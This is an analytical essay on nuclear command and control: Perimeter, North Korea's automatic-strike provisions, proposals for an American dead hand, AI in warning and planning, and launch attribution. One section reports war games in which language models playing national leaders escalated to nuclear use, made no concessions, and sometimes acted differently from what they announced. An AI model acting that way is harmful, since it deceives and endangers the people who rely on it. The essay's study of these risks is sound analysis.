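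The crew would accept the order because their commander had opened the safe according to the rules, and they need no code from ashore. Nobody outside the submarine could check his reasoning. The only copies of the prime minister's instructions would be in the submarines' safes, so an enemy who saw a missile rise from the ocean, perhaps weeks after the attack on Britain, could not tell whether the prime minister had ordered the launch or had left the choice to the commander.

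## Systems that pass on launch authority automatically

A British submarine commander who suspects that London has been destroyed must decide for himself whether it has, and an American general with delegated authority had to decide whether he could still reach the president. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that used instruments to make part of this kind of judgment. Western writers often call it the "dead hand", a term for any system that enables or carries out retaliation after an attack has killed the leaders or cut them off.

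### Perimeter, step by step

The best-known history of Perimeter is *The Dead Hand*, by the American journalist David Hoffman. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes his description of how it worked, and Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, add details of the sensors. Together they give this sequence:

1. In a crisis, "higher authority" flips a switch to give what Hoffman calls the "permission sanction". Duty officers hurry to hardened concrete globes deep underground.
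2. Sensors measure radiation, ground shocks and air pressure for signs that a nuclear weapon has exploded on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detect an explosion, the equipment tests whether a communications link to the leadership still works.
4. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to an officer in the bunker.
5. The officers can then fire command rockets. These are modified SS-17 missiles that transmit a launch signal to the nuclear missiles still in their silos.

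Hoffman writes that officers in Perimeter's bunker "could launch", and Bruce Blair, who brought the system to Western attention in 1993, also described a human crew. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz say that the system automatically delegated launch authority to a lower-level official. So a person was involved in the launch, but instruments helped establish that the leaders were gone. Popular accounts often claim instead that Perimeter, once switched on, can fire the whole arsenal by itself. That idea is older than the system, since Nikita Khrushchev remarked in 1959 that "our rockets will fire automatically".

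The accounts differ on how much the equipment did. Hoffman writes that the officers could act when three conditions all held: the sanction, seismic evidence of nuclear strikes and the loss of all communications. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a system that runs the tests itself and then transfers authority. In Hoffman's account, an officer who doubted an instrument might have been able to say that a condition had not been met, whereas in Schwartz and Horowitz's he would have learned only that the decision was now his.

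Until 1991, the United States had rockets that, like Perimeter's, could broadcast launch orders, but they only carried messages from people who already had the authority to send them. The command rockets alone therefore did not make Perimeter a dead hand.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile-force colonel who specialised in communications, and Zheleznyakov, another Soviet veteran, said that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, according to a *Wired* article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. By their account, a leader who received a doubtful warning would not have to launch, because he could switch Perimeter on and wait, sure of retaliation.

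This is plausible, because Perimeter's sensors responded to different evidence from the warning network. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes a network of radars and satellites for detecting missiles in flight. Sunlight caused a false satellite warning in 1983, but it would not have set off Perimeter's seismic sensors. However, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov may have wanted to present the system in a good light, and their account of its purpose doesn't show that any leader would have waited. Perimeter also would not have restrained a leader who doubted that it would survive an attack.

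Russian statements about Perimeter reveal little about how it works now. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, then commander of the missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that it existed and was on duty, which is reasonable evidence that some version was still in service that year. Viktor Yesin, a retired general who had been the force's chief of staff, later said that it was functioning and had been improved, but Warrior Maven points out that it is unclear what he meant by either word. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the "dead hand" in an online quarrel with President Trump, but this taunt is no evidence of whether an officer still sits in the bunker.

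### Whose order would it be?

If the command rockets had flown, the leader who gave the permission sanction would have had the best claim to have authorised the launch. He would have decided in advance that the forces should retaliate under certain conditions, as a British prime minister may do in a letter of last resort. He would have given the sanction during the crisis, more recently than most such letters are written, but he could not have withdrawn it once he was cut off. The term "higher authority" is also vague. In some accounts, senior military commanders could activate the system, so the sanction might not have come from the political leadership.

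The designers had no authority to order a nuclear strike, but they determined what the leader's order meant in practice. He might have thought he was saying "retaliate if the Americans destroy us". The designers had to turn that into a level of ground shock, a level of radiation and a test of whether a communications line was dead. If these thresholds didn't match his intention, they could all be met and lead to a launch he would never have wanted.

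Suppose, for illustration, that while Perimeter is on, the sensors falsely indicate a nuclear explosion on 1 day in 10,000, and the link to the leadership fails for ordinary reasons on 1 day in 100. If the two faults are unrelated, both occur on the same day about once in a million days. But an accidental nuclear explosion near the capital could set off the sensors and cut the link at once. If the chance of that is 1 in 100,000 a day, it is ten times as likely as the coincidence. The sensors would have detected a real explosion, and the leaders might really be dead, but nobody would have attacked.

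The crew's role depends on whether the officers were free to refuse. If they were, Perimeter was a form of predelegation, and they would have shared responsibility for the decision. If their instructions required them to launch once the conditions held, they were carrying out the leader's earlier order, as a Minuteman crew carries out a president's. Hoffman's "could launch" fits either reading. The officers might have refused whatever the rules were, but they would have been underground with no contact and little information beyond their instruments. There may have been nobody after them who could object, since Warrior Maven describes a signal that goes straight to the missiles.

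### North Korea's "automatic" strike

North Korea's law of September 2022 requires a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack by hostile forces places the nuclear command system "in danger". The strike must follow an "operation plan decided in advance", but the passage does not describe a machine that would launch it. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* connects the clause with a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill Kim Jong Un before he can give an order.

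An instruction to officers could use the same words. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), an analysis on a website devoted to North Korea, considers a comparison with Perimeter but points to another clause, under which a command organisation whose members Kim appoints assists him "in the whole course from decision concerning nuclear weapons to execution". This suggests that people would be involved in a launch. According to the analysis, the most likely reading is that Kim prepares an order beforehand to launch available weapons from chosen sites at chosen targets, and surviving officials pass it on without reviewing it.

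Other specialists see a larger role for those officials. The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* reports that Ankit Panda, a specialist on nuclear policy, thinks the wording may mean a senior official would authorise strikes if Kim were killed. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, from an Asia-Pacific network that works on nuclear risks, suggests that the command organisation might weigh political and economic considerations as well as military ones. 38 North finds nothing in the law that passes launch authority to a successor, so on its reading a strike after Kim's death would still be Kim's order, whereas on Panda's reading the order would come from a senior official.

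As written, the North Korean trigger is looser than Perimeter's. Perimeter required nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, while the 2022 clause requires only danger to the command system. A conventional missile aimed at a headquarters might therefore be enough, even if Kim were alive and in contact with his forces. The clause doesn't specify who decides when the command system is in danger.

Kim has political reasons for preferring a fixed order. Naming a successor could create a rival, and the high turnover among his generals suggests he doesn't trust them with discretion. 38 North considers the arrangement fragile, because an enemy who doubted that the order would get through would have a strong incentive to target Kim. He might then feel pressure to use his weapons before he lost them.

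North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) translates the new Article 89, which gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and says he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. The institute calls this North Korea's first mention of delegation in nuclear command. It does not know whether Kim would delegate in practice, and the provision is weak evidence that he has already done so.

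Some news reports described the change differently. *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays a claim that the constitution now requires retaliation if an enemy assassinates Kim. In the institute's translation, Article 89 permits delegation but does not require such retaliation. Some of these reports attribute wording to the constitution that is nearly identical to the 2022 law, so they have probably conflated the two texts. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that an official website published the full constitution in November.

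### The argument over an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that the United States might need an automated system of its own. They wrote that Russian and Chinese modernisation was shrinking the time American leaders would have to detect a launch, decide what to do and send an order. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could arrive before the president had made a considered decision. They proposed an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", with responses chosen in advance.

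They returned to the subject five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, citing China's nuclear expansion, Russia's threats during the war in Ukraine and North Korea's growing arsenal. They asked whether the existing command system would let a president make a timely and accurate decision to retaliate, and answered, "We do not know." That answer is fair given the public evidence, but it is a better argument for testing and strengthening the system than for automating it.

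Lowther and McGiffin's proposal also differs from Perimeter more than its title suggests. Perimeter was meant for a situation in which the leaders had been killed, and it could wait for nuclear explosions. Lowther and McGiffin are worried about the minutes before the first warheads land. A machine that helps in those minutes has to act on warnings of attack, and false warnings have been common enough to make this reliance on warnings the weakest point of the plan.

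O'Brien (2019) replied within a month, in *Whither Skynet?*, that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Critics of nuclear automation first point to the risk of false alarms. War on the Rocks argues that automated systems often lack the sense of context that led Stanislav Petrov to doubt a warning of a five-missile attack in 1983. A designer could write a rule about small attacks, but such rules cover only oddities that someone has foreseen. A system also cannot learn to tell real attacks from false alarms from training data, because almost no data on nuclear war exist.

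An automatic system can produce wrong results if people give it biased data. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of *Delegating Destruction*, describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selective information that tended to confirm their fears, and its biased results contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise in 1983.

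Another objection is that an enemy might hack an automated system to disable it before attacking, or a third party might feed it false data to start a war between two others. Disconnecting the system from the internet would not be enough to protect it, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility showed. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite war games in which some groups of officers, officials and academics were given a way to exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this exploit launched a nuclear attack. People ran the command system they were attacking, so the result counts against all vulnerable systems, not just automated ones. Automation adds the danger that forged data could cause a launch without any person first being convinced by it.

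The objection from need seems to me the strongest of them.

The United States keeps many of its warheads on submarines at sea, which an attacker can't reliably find, so its ability to retaliate doesn't depend on a decision within minutes. It also has successors to the president, and command aircraft that can launch land-based missiles by radio. A faster machine would mainly help to launch missiles from silos before they were destroyed, but it would be acting on a warning that might be false.

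Russia has more reason to want a dead hand. It relies more heavily on land-based missiles, and its leaders have long feared that missiles fired from nearby submarines or from Europe could destroy Moscow before they could respond. Schwartz and Horowitz note that automation might appeal to leaders whose forces might not survive a first strike, a description that fits North Korea even better. The existence of Perimeter is a poor argument for copying it, because Russia's reasons, even if sound, may not apply to a country with a more secure submarine force.

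### Threatening with a machine

Perimeter was defensive because it was meant to guarantee retaliation. A leader could also use automation to make an aggressive threat more believable. Such threats are hard to make against a nuclear-armed opponent, who knows that carrying them out would invite destruction. Handing the decision to a computer might persuade the opponent that the threat is real, because the computer would launch when its conditions were met, regardless of the consequences. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car.

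An experiment presented British respondents with an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, artificial intelligence launches automatically if Russia's warning systems detect such an attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order. In the automated version, respondents are also told that the system is switched on.

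In the first two studies, members of the public each saw only one of these two threats. The second study left out the sentences saying that a computer, or Putin, would make the final decision, because that contrast might have exaggerated the effect. In the third study, Members of Parliament saw both versions in random order.

| | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
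|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | 12 points higher with automation | Higher | About 39% in both versions |
| Willingness to back down | Greater | No significant difference | Greater |
| Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary threat. Among MPs, support for defying the automated threat was about nine percentage points lower than for the ordinary one, a difference of ten or eleven people in a sample of 117. Many respondents were still willing to defy Putin, with 42% to 47% in the first study supporting the use of missiles or strike aircraft, depending on the version.

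The results for MPs don't fit the theory well. Automation was supposed to make them back down by making the threat more credible, but they thought a launch was about equally likely with or without it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have expected backing down to be easier to justify to the public. Either explanation could be true, but the study didn't test them. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* summarizes the results as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but only the first study clearly found both effects.

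The experiment also confirmed to respondents that the system was on, which a real government would struggle to verify. If people had a 25% chance of believing a Russian claim of automation, and otherwise treated it as an ordinary threat, the 12-point gain in the first study would shrink to about 3 points. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that uncertainty could weaken the effect, though they also think that even a possibility of automation might frighten an opponent.

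Russia could demonstrate such a system to make the claim more believable. A successful test would show that a computer could launch a missile, but not that Putin was unable to stop it. If NATO suspected a hidden override, it would have to guess what Putin would do, as with an ordinary threat. A survey also can't show how ministers would behave with real missiles pointed at them, or whether the machine would work.

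## Artificial intelligence in warning, advice and message handling

A dead hand system transfers the power to launch, whereas the uses of artificial intelligence (AI) that American officials describe would leave that power with the president. Software would support the decision by doing work such as interpreting sensor data, comparing plans and keeping equipment running. But software that selects the information or options presented to the president helps shape his order, and the codes on the order do not show that influence.

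### What is in use and what is only planned

Nuclear forces have used automation for decades, and people now call much of it AI. Mishra and Reiner explain that planners have preferred *deterministic* software, which always gives the same output for the same input, because people can inspect and verify its logic. A *machine learning* program infers patterns from examples, and even its makers may be unable to explain a particular result. *Language models*, which generate text, are one kind of machine learning. Officials often don't specify which kind of software they mean.

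*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists five functions of American NC3 from the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The table sorts the public evidence on AI by those functions.

| Function | Reported in use | Possible or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and assessing an attack | Rule-based identification of launches; a NORAD program that merges data from more than 300 sensors | Learning software that recognises signs of an attack |
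| Planning | Data analysis for B-52 missions | Tools that speed up commanders' decisions |
| Conferences with the president | Nothing documented | AI in presidential voice conferencing |
| Sending and receiving orders | Nothing documented | AI in very-low-frequency receivers and aircrew terminals |
| Managing the forces | Drones that inspect B-52s; software that predicts equipment failures | AI in certifying nuclear equipment |

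The possible uses in conferencing, receivers and terminals come from an Air Force centre's list of focus areas, cited in Saalman's 2026 survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*. The survey's chapters are more cautious than its summary and are safer to rely on. The chapter on American systems mentions only a "potential" for AI in the aircrew terminal, but the summary lists the terminal among areas where AI may already be present. The summary also says that China has integrated AI functions into its H-6N bomber, while the chapter says the bomber "may have some level of AI inclusion".

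General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, gave the best public evidence of how far AI had reached into the core of the American system. He told the Senate in March 2025 that his command "will use" AI to speed up human decisions, and that there were opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture". He is unlikely to have described a gap if machine-learning software were already handling launch orders. But his testimony is now eighteen months old, and he would not have discussed secret programmes in public.

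AI for maintenance is better documented. Saalman describes drones that collect data on the surface of B-52s, which makes inspections faster and safer. She finds no explicit mention of AI on the Trident missile, and says that the Minuteman III's guidance is sophisticated but does not learn or adapt as an AI system would.

There is less evidence on defending American nuclear networks. In December 2024 the Pentagon announced four pilot projects to apply generative AI to 15 kinds of task, including command and control, decision support and cyber security. The projects covered military work in general, so they don't show that any such tool protects a nuclear network.

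Much of the evidence on China comes from contracts and research papers. A state missile company began work in 2015 on using deep learning to recognise targets and combine data from several radars. The air force's early-warning academy has reportedly developed AI to predict the paths of hypersonic missiles. In November 2020 the military branch then responsible for cyber operations reportedly ordered an AI-based platform to detect cyber threats and give early warning of them. Saalman says this kind of work could serve nuclear forces. But a contract shows only that the military wanted a system, and none of these examples involves AI in passing orders from Xi Jinping to a launch crew.

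Saalman doesn't cover Russia. SIPRI (2025) reports that all nine nuclear states, including Russia, are investing in military AI to make better and faster decisions, but that finding covers their armed forces as a whole. Russian officers' vague remarks about improvements to Perimeter are not evidence that it uses machine learning.

### Selecting the evidence

A warning tool turns signals from satellites, radars and other sources into something an officer can read in seconds, such as a track on a map or a line of text. It discards the signals it classifies as noise and groups the rest by object. If a language model writes the summary, it might describe a 60% match as "probable attack", and a president would probably remember the phrase rather than the percentage.

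Pathfinder, NORAD's data-merging program, shows why commanders want such tools. Mishra and Reiner report that NORAD's data used to be held in separate systems, so nobody could see all of it, and that operators can now assess threats faster. But officers at other headquarters exposed the false attack of November 1979 because they could compare NORAD's display with sensor data that reached them directly. If every headquarters relied on the same merged data, they would lose that check.

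The loss can be large. In the earlier example, two independent sensors gave 980 true and about 1,000 false double alarms in a billion days. If officers now see only a merged report, and on 1 day in 10,000 the software wrongly reports that both sensors have detected an attack, that adds 100,000 false double alarms. The chance that a double alarm means an attack then falls from about 50% to about 1%. The sensors are as good as before, but the officers can no longer tell whether both detected an attack or the software wrongly reported that they did.

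The remedy is to keep sending at least two unprocessed feeds to people who don't depend on the merged display. The tool should also show which sensors each statement is based on and what data it has discarded. Officers could then use the merged display to notice a possible attack and the separate feeds to confirm it.

### Drafting the options

A planning tool would use the president's objectives, the state of the forces and an assessment of the enemy to produce a ranked list of strikes with their expected effects. Today, planners and lawyers prepare the options in the black book long before a crisis. Software would be most useful if the president wanted an option that wasn't in the book, but people would then have the least time to review its work.

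Any ranking contains a judgment about what matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Strike A destroys 90% of its targets and kills 200,000 civilians. Strike B destroys 80% and kills 50,000. The tool gives one point for each per cent of targets destroyed and subtracts *c* points for every 10,000 deaths:

- Strike A scores 90 − 20*c*.
- Strike B scores 80 − 5*c*.

A ranks first if *c* is below about 0.67, and B ranks first above that. Someone chose *c*, perhaps years earlier and for a different war. A president who takes the top option accepts that person's view of what 150,000 lives are worth, though he may believe the decision was entirely his own.

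The tool could also leave an option out. If it lists only five strikes, a president in a hurry might not think to ask about waiting ten minutes. The display should always include the options of waiting and of not striking, and show how the ranking changes under different weights. Lawyers can review the weights in advance even when they can't review the particular strike. A small group of planners working without the tool could catch some of its omissions, if they had time.

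### Language models in simulated crises

The most direct evidence on how language models handle such choices comes from war games. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. In the first, by Rivera and colleagues, several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In the second, by Lamparth and colleagues, models were more aggressive than human experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed.

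Payne, who works at King's College London, had three newer models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw descriptions of these actions without numbers.

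| Model | Games reaching tactical nuclear use | Games reaching strategic nuclear threats | Games reaching all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The wins exclude games that a model played against itself. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear moves.

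GPT-5.2 escalated much further when the scenario set a deadline. The median of the highest levels it reached was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale where tactical nuclear use starts at 450 and all-out war is 1,000. A test without a deadline would have made it look safe, which matters because a president deciding whether to launch on warning always has a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

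The rules of the game explain some of the aggression. The side that had escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A game could also end through surrender, mutual destruction or the turn limit. Civilian deaths did not count. Conceding was usually bad play under these rules, though Payne finds the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He has published his code, so other researchers could reward restraint and see whether the models still make no concessions.

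The forecasts are more relevant to advice. In one game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12. It wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but predicted only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. A leader who read only the forecast would have missed the warning in Claude's reasoning.

Another of Payne's examples, which he counts as a dramatic failure, is weaker because Gemini's forecast was much closer to what GPT-5.2 chose than to what happened. Gemini predicted a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 selected a "Final Nuclear Warning". The simulation's accident rule, which occasionally replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one, then turned the warning into an all-out strike.

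The models in these games played leaders rather than advisers, and no human read their reasoning before they acted. A president advised by a model could ask it for the case against a strike or ignore its answer, but might also trust a fluent answer too much, a risk the games could not test. Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

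### Carrying the order

Message-handling software would convert an order from the command centre into a form that a particular radio or terminal can use. It might also route the order around a damaged transmitter. A fault could alter, delay or lose the order. In June 1980, a faulty chip similarly altered warning messages by changing zeros to twos.

The best protection against alteration is a one-time tag of the kind described earlier, because software without the key can't work out the right tag for a changed order. The routing software can therefore be complex without weakening this protection.

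This protection only works after the command centre has attached the tag. If software in the centre converts the president's spoken choice into the wrong plan number, the centre will tag the wrong order and every crew will accept it as genuine. An officer could catch the error by translating the finished message back into plain words, without using the same software, and reading it to the president before sending it. This check takes seconds, but it would use up part of the minute or so reportedly needed to prepare the message.

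A tag also can't reveal that a message never arrived. Sending copies by several routes helps, unless the same program controls all of them.

An Emergency Action Message is so short that there is little reason to let a language model write or reformat it. Congress seems to share this caution. Hays quotes a policy statement in the defence law for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise "the validation of communication from command authorities".

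### An imitated leader

Software can now copy a voice from recordings, and there are plenty of recordings of every president. An imitation would still fail the command centre's check, because the officers ask for a code from the president's card, which recordings of his speeches would not contain. The caller would also need access to the secure line.

Voice imitation makes a lost card more dangerous, because someone who found the card and could imitate the voice well would then need only access to the line. Officers should therefore treat a familiar voice as very weak evidence of who is speaking.

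The president's advisers are easier to impersonate. Published accounts of the procedure describe a code for the president but none for them. If a fake defence secretary convinced the president that radar had confirmed an attack, and he ordered a launch, the order and the code would be real and every later check would succeed. A secure conference line makes this deception difficult. It would be easier if the president first heard of the attack in a call to his mobile phone, which some people with experience of the system think could happen.

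In July 2025 the State Department warned its diplomats that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to foreign ministers and American politicians. A simple defence is for the recipient to call the supposed sender back on a known number. Advisers could also carry codes of their own to prove their identity.

Warning staff often act on a voice alone. The officer who sent Hawaii's false alert in 2018 was responding to a recording played over the telephone, and an attacker could make a more convincing recording. The public has even less information for judging whether a message is real. In March 2022 a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. It was crude and he quickly denied it, but a leader in a bunker might not be able to appear on television in time to deny a fake.

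If the Air Force did put AI into presidential voice conferencing, the software could alter words on a genuine call. Some speech software reconstructs sounds lost on a poor connection, and a wrong guess can produce a clear word that the speaker never said. Nobody has publicly reported such software on the president's line. If it were used there, officers would hear a partly synthetic voice, and reading the order back would matter even more.

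### A signature on an unchecked picture

A person then approves the result. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make that approval a much weaker safeguard than it appears.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The participants had to identify aircraft and could take suggestions from a human or an AI aid. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Presidents and ministers may well know a little about AI, which would put them in the group most prone to the bias. But the participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, so the result is only suggestive for trained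 warning officers.

Suppose a tool gives a wrong assessment in 10 of 1,000 cases, and an officer who checks the evidence properly catches 90% of the errors. One error then gets through. If the same officer checks properly only one time in five and otherwise accepts the tool's assessment, he catches 18% of the errors, and about eight get through. In both cases, the log would show an officer's approval beside every assessment.

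Additional approvals don't necessarily make a warning more reliable. If three officers approve the same summary and none of them can see the data behind it, they haven't verified that it is accurate. The president approves last and may be the least informed, since he sees only what every earlier stage has passed on. The order is still legally his, but it adds almost no evidence of an attack beyond the summary he was shown.

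For this reason SIPRI wants to extend the debate beyond "human in the loop" to how much control people need. A practical test would be to ask what information an officer would need to reject the machine's assessment, and whether it was available at the time. If that information was in a raw radar feed that nobody in the room could open, the officer could do little except agree with the machine, despite being in the loop.

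### More time or more speed

Supporters of AI argue that better detection would give leaders more time. If software cut the first assessment of an attack from three minutes to one, a president with less than ten minutes to decide would gain two minutes. Cotton has called machine learning "a force multiplier" but insists that it must never make the decision. Saalman cites some Chinese specialists who make a similar case. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when states don't trust each other, and a 2022 article argued that more reliable warning could reduce misjudgment.

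The two minutes are useful only if people use them to check. Cotton also wants faster decisions, but a faster decision on the same evidence would be no safer. To get the benefit, a command should set a rule for using the time saved, such as requiring officers to wait for radar data.

Extra time for one side may also make the other less secure. The Tsinghua report warned that AI-assisted reconnaissance could help the United States track mobile missile launchers, which would make Chinese and Russian leaders less sure they could retaliate and increase the pressure on them to strike first.

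Other doubts concern the software. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, a strong advocate of military AI who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in 2019 that nuclear command and control was the one area where he had reservations. Hays sees real benefits, but points out that replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems gives an enemy new ways to attack them. A Chinese specialist on internet governance, whom Saalman also cites, worries that officials in an emergency would doubt the decisions of a system whose workings they could not see. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it could lead them to dismiss a real warning.

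According to CNAS's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the American defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. The balance depends a lot on the task. The case for AI is strongest in maintenance and in finding faulty sensors, because a technician can open the equipment and check whether the software was right. It is weakest in judging whether an attack is real, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to learn from.

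### What investigators would need

After the false alarm of November 1979, months of testing failed to reproduce the fault. Learning software would make this harder, because engineers may have retrained or updated it before anyone investigates. To reconstruct who decided what, investigators would need:

- the sensor data as they arrived, with times, before any software processed them;
- the exact version of each program, with its settings and any instructions given to a language model;
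- what the software discarded, including rejected detections and options that it left off the list;
- what each person saw and heard, and when;
- which officers checked the evidence, what they compared it with, and any objections they raised;
- the president's own words, with a recording from before any speech software altered them;
- the message at each stage, from the spoken choice to the text that the crews received.

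The record needs protection too. Each entry could carry a check number calculated from the previous entry, so that an entry changed later would no longer match the rest. Copies would have to be kept where an attack on the command centre wouldn't destroy them. A complete record would be a valuable target for spies, so it would need close guarding, but it would still be worth keeping. After a nuclear war there might be nobody to read it, so its main use would be after false alarms and single launches.

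If a language model was involved, investigators should keep its stated reasons but not assume that they caused its output. Payne had the models write their assessments before choosing an action, so the assessments could not be justifications invented afterwards. But in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it.

Payne's study shows how easily people can lose track of who or what made a decision, even with full logs. In one game GPT-5.2 selected an "Expanded Nuclear Campaign", and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. Payne explains this in his main text but writes in a footnote that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. The main text is almost certainly right, because it gives the original choice and explains what changed it. An investigator who had only the footnote would blame the model for a strike it had not selected.

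## How an adversary judges whether a launch or intrusion was ordered

A rival government trying to reconstruct a launch would have to rely on its own sensors and spies, because it would have no logs to read. If a missile is in flight, the government has to reach a judgment before the missile lands.

An unexpected launch has four main explanations. The other state's leader may have ordered it. A subordinate may have fired without an order, as the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 apparently came close to doing in 1962. The launch may have been an accident. Or a third party may have staged it to start a war between the two states, which strategists call a *catalytic* war.

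| Explanation | Evidence within minutes | Evidence after hours, weeks or months |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's order | Many missiles heading for forces or command posts; other forces leaving their bases | Intercepted orders, demands, further attacks |
| Subordinate acting alone | A launch from one unit while the rest of the force stays quiet | Arrests, contradictory orders |
| Accident | One missile, an odd course, no obvious target | Wreckage, maintenance records |
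| Third party | A launch point that doesn't fit the suspect's bases or patrol areas | Forensic study of the debris or software |

The early evidence is often ambiguous. A single missile on an odd course suggests an accident, but a leader might fire just one, as a warning or to destroy a headquarters before a larger attack. A hundred missiles from many bases would almost rule out an accident or a launch by a lone officer, and the main doubt would then be whether the warning was a false alarm.

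The launch site helps identify which state fired a missile from land. A satellite can locate the site almost at once, and few states have long-range missiles. A missile launched from the open ocean is harder to attribute, since several navies have submarines that could have fired it.

An intruder in a computer network may leave no reliable evidence of where they are. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, someone broke into Pentagon computers, and officials suspected the Iraqis. Within weeks investigators had traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. Twenty years later, malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. It contained false clues that pointed to North Korea, and American prosecutors did not charge Russian military intelligence officers with the attack until October 2020.

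A victim who correctly identifies the intruder in a nuclear command network may still not know whether the intruder is spying or preparing to disable the network, because both begin with gaining access.

### A missile in Mian Channu

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. Pakistan's military said its air-defence centre detected a fast object over Indian territory at 6:43 p.m. The object turned towards Pakistan, crossed the border and hit the ground near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50, after 3 minutes and 44 seconds in Pakistani airspace. It killed nobody. India later confirmed it was a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, and Pakistani officers said it was unarmed.

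The two governments then exchanged statements for more than five months:

- On 10 March Pakistan's military spokesman made the incident public and asked India to explain it.
- On 11 March India's defence ministry said that a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had caused an accidental firing. It called the incident deeply regrettable and announced a high-level inquiry.
- On 12 March Pakistan's foreign ministry rejected an internal inquiry as insufficient and demanded a joint one.
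- On 15 March India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told Parliament that the government was reviewing its procedures for operating, maintaining and inspecting such systems.
- On 23 August the Indian Air Force said that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them. Pakistan called the findings inadequate and again asked for a joint inquiry.

Pakistan's questions of 12 March show what a state wants to know when it doubts an explanation. Pakistan asked what safeguards India had against accidental launches, what kind of missile this was, and how it had come to turn towards Pakistan. It asked whether the missile could destroy itself in flight and, if so, why it hadn't. It also asked whether India kept missiles ready to fire during routine maintenance, and whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the missile. The last question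 raises the possibility that a subordinate acted alone, which India's account of a malfunction had left out.

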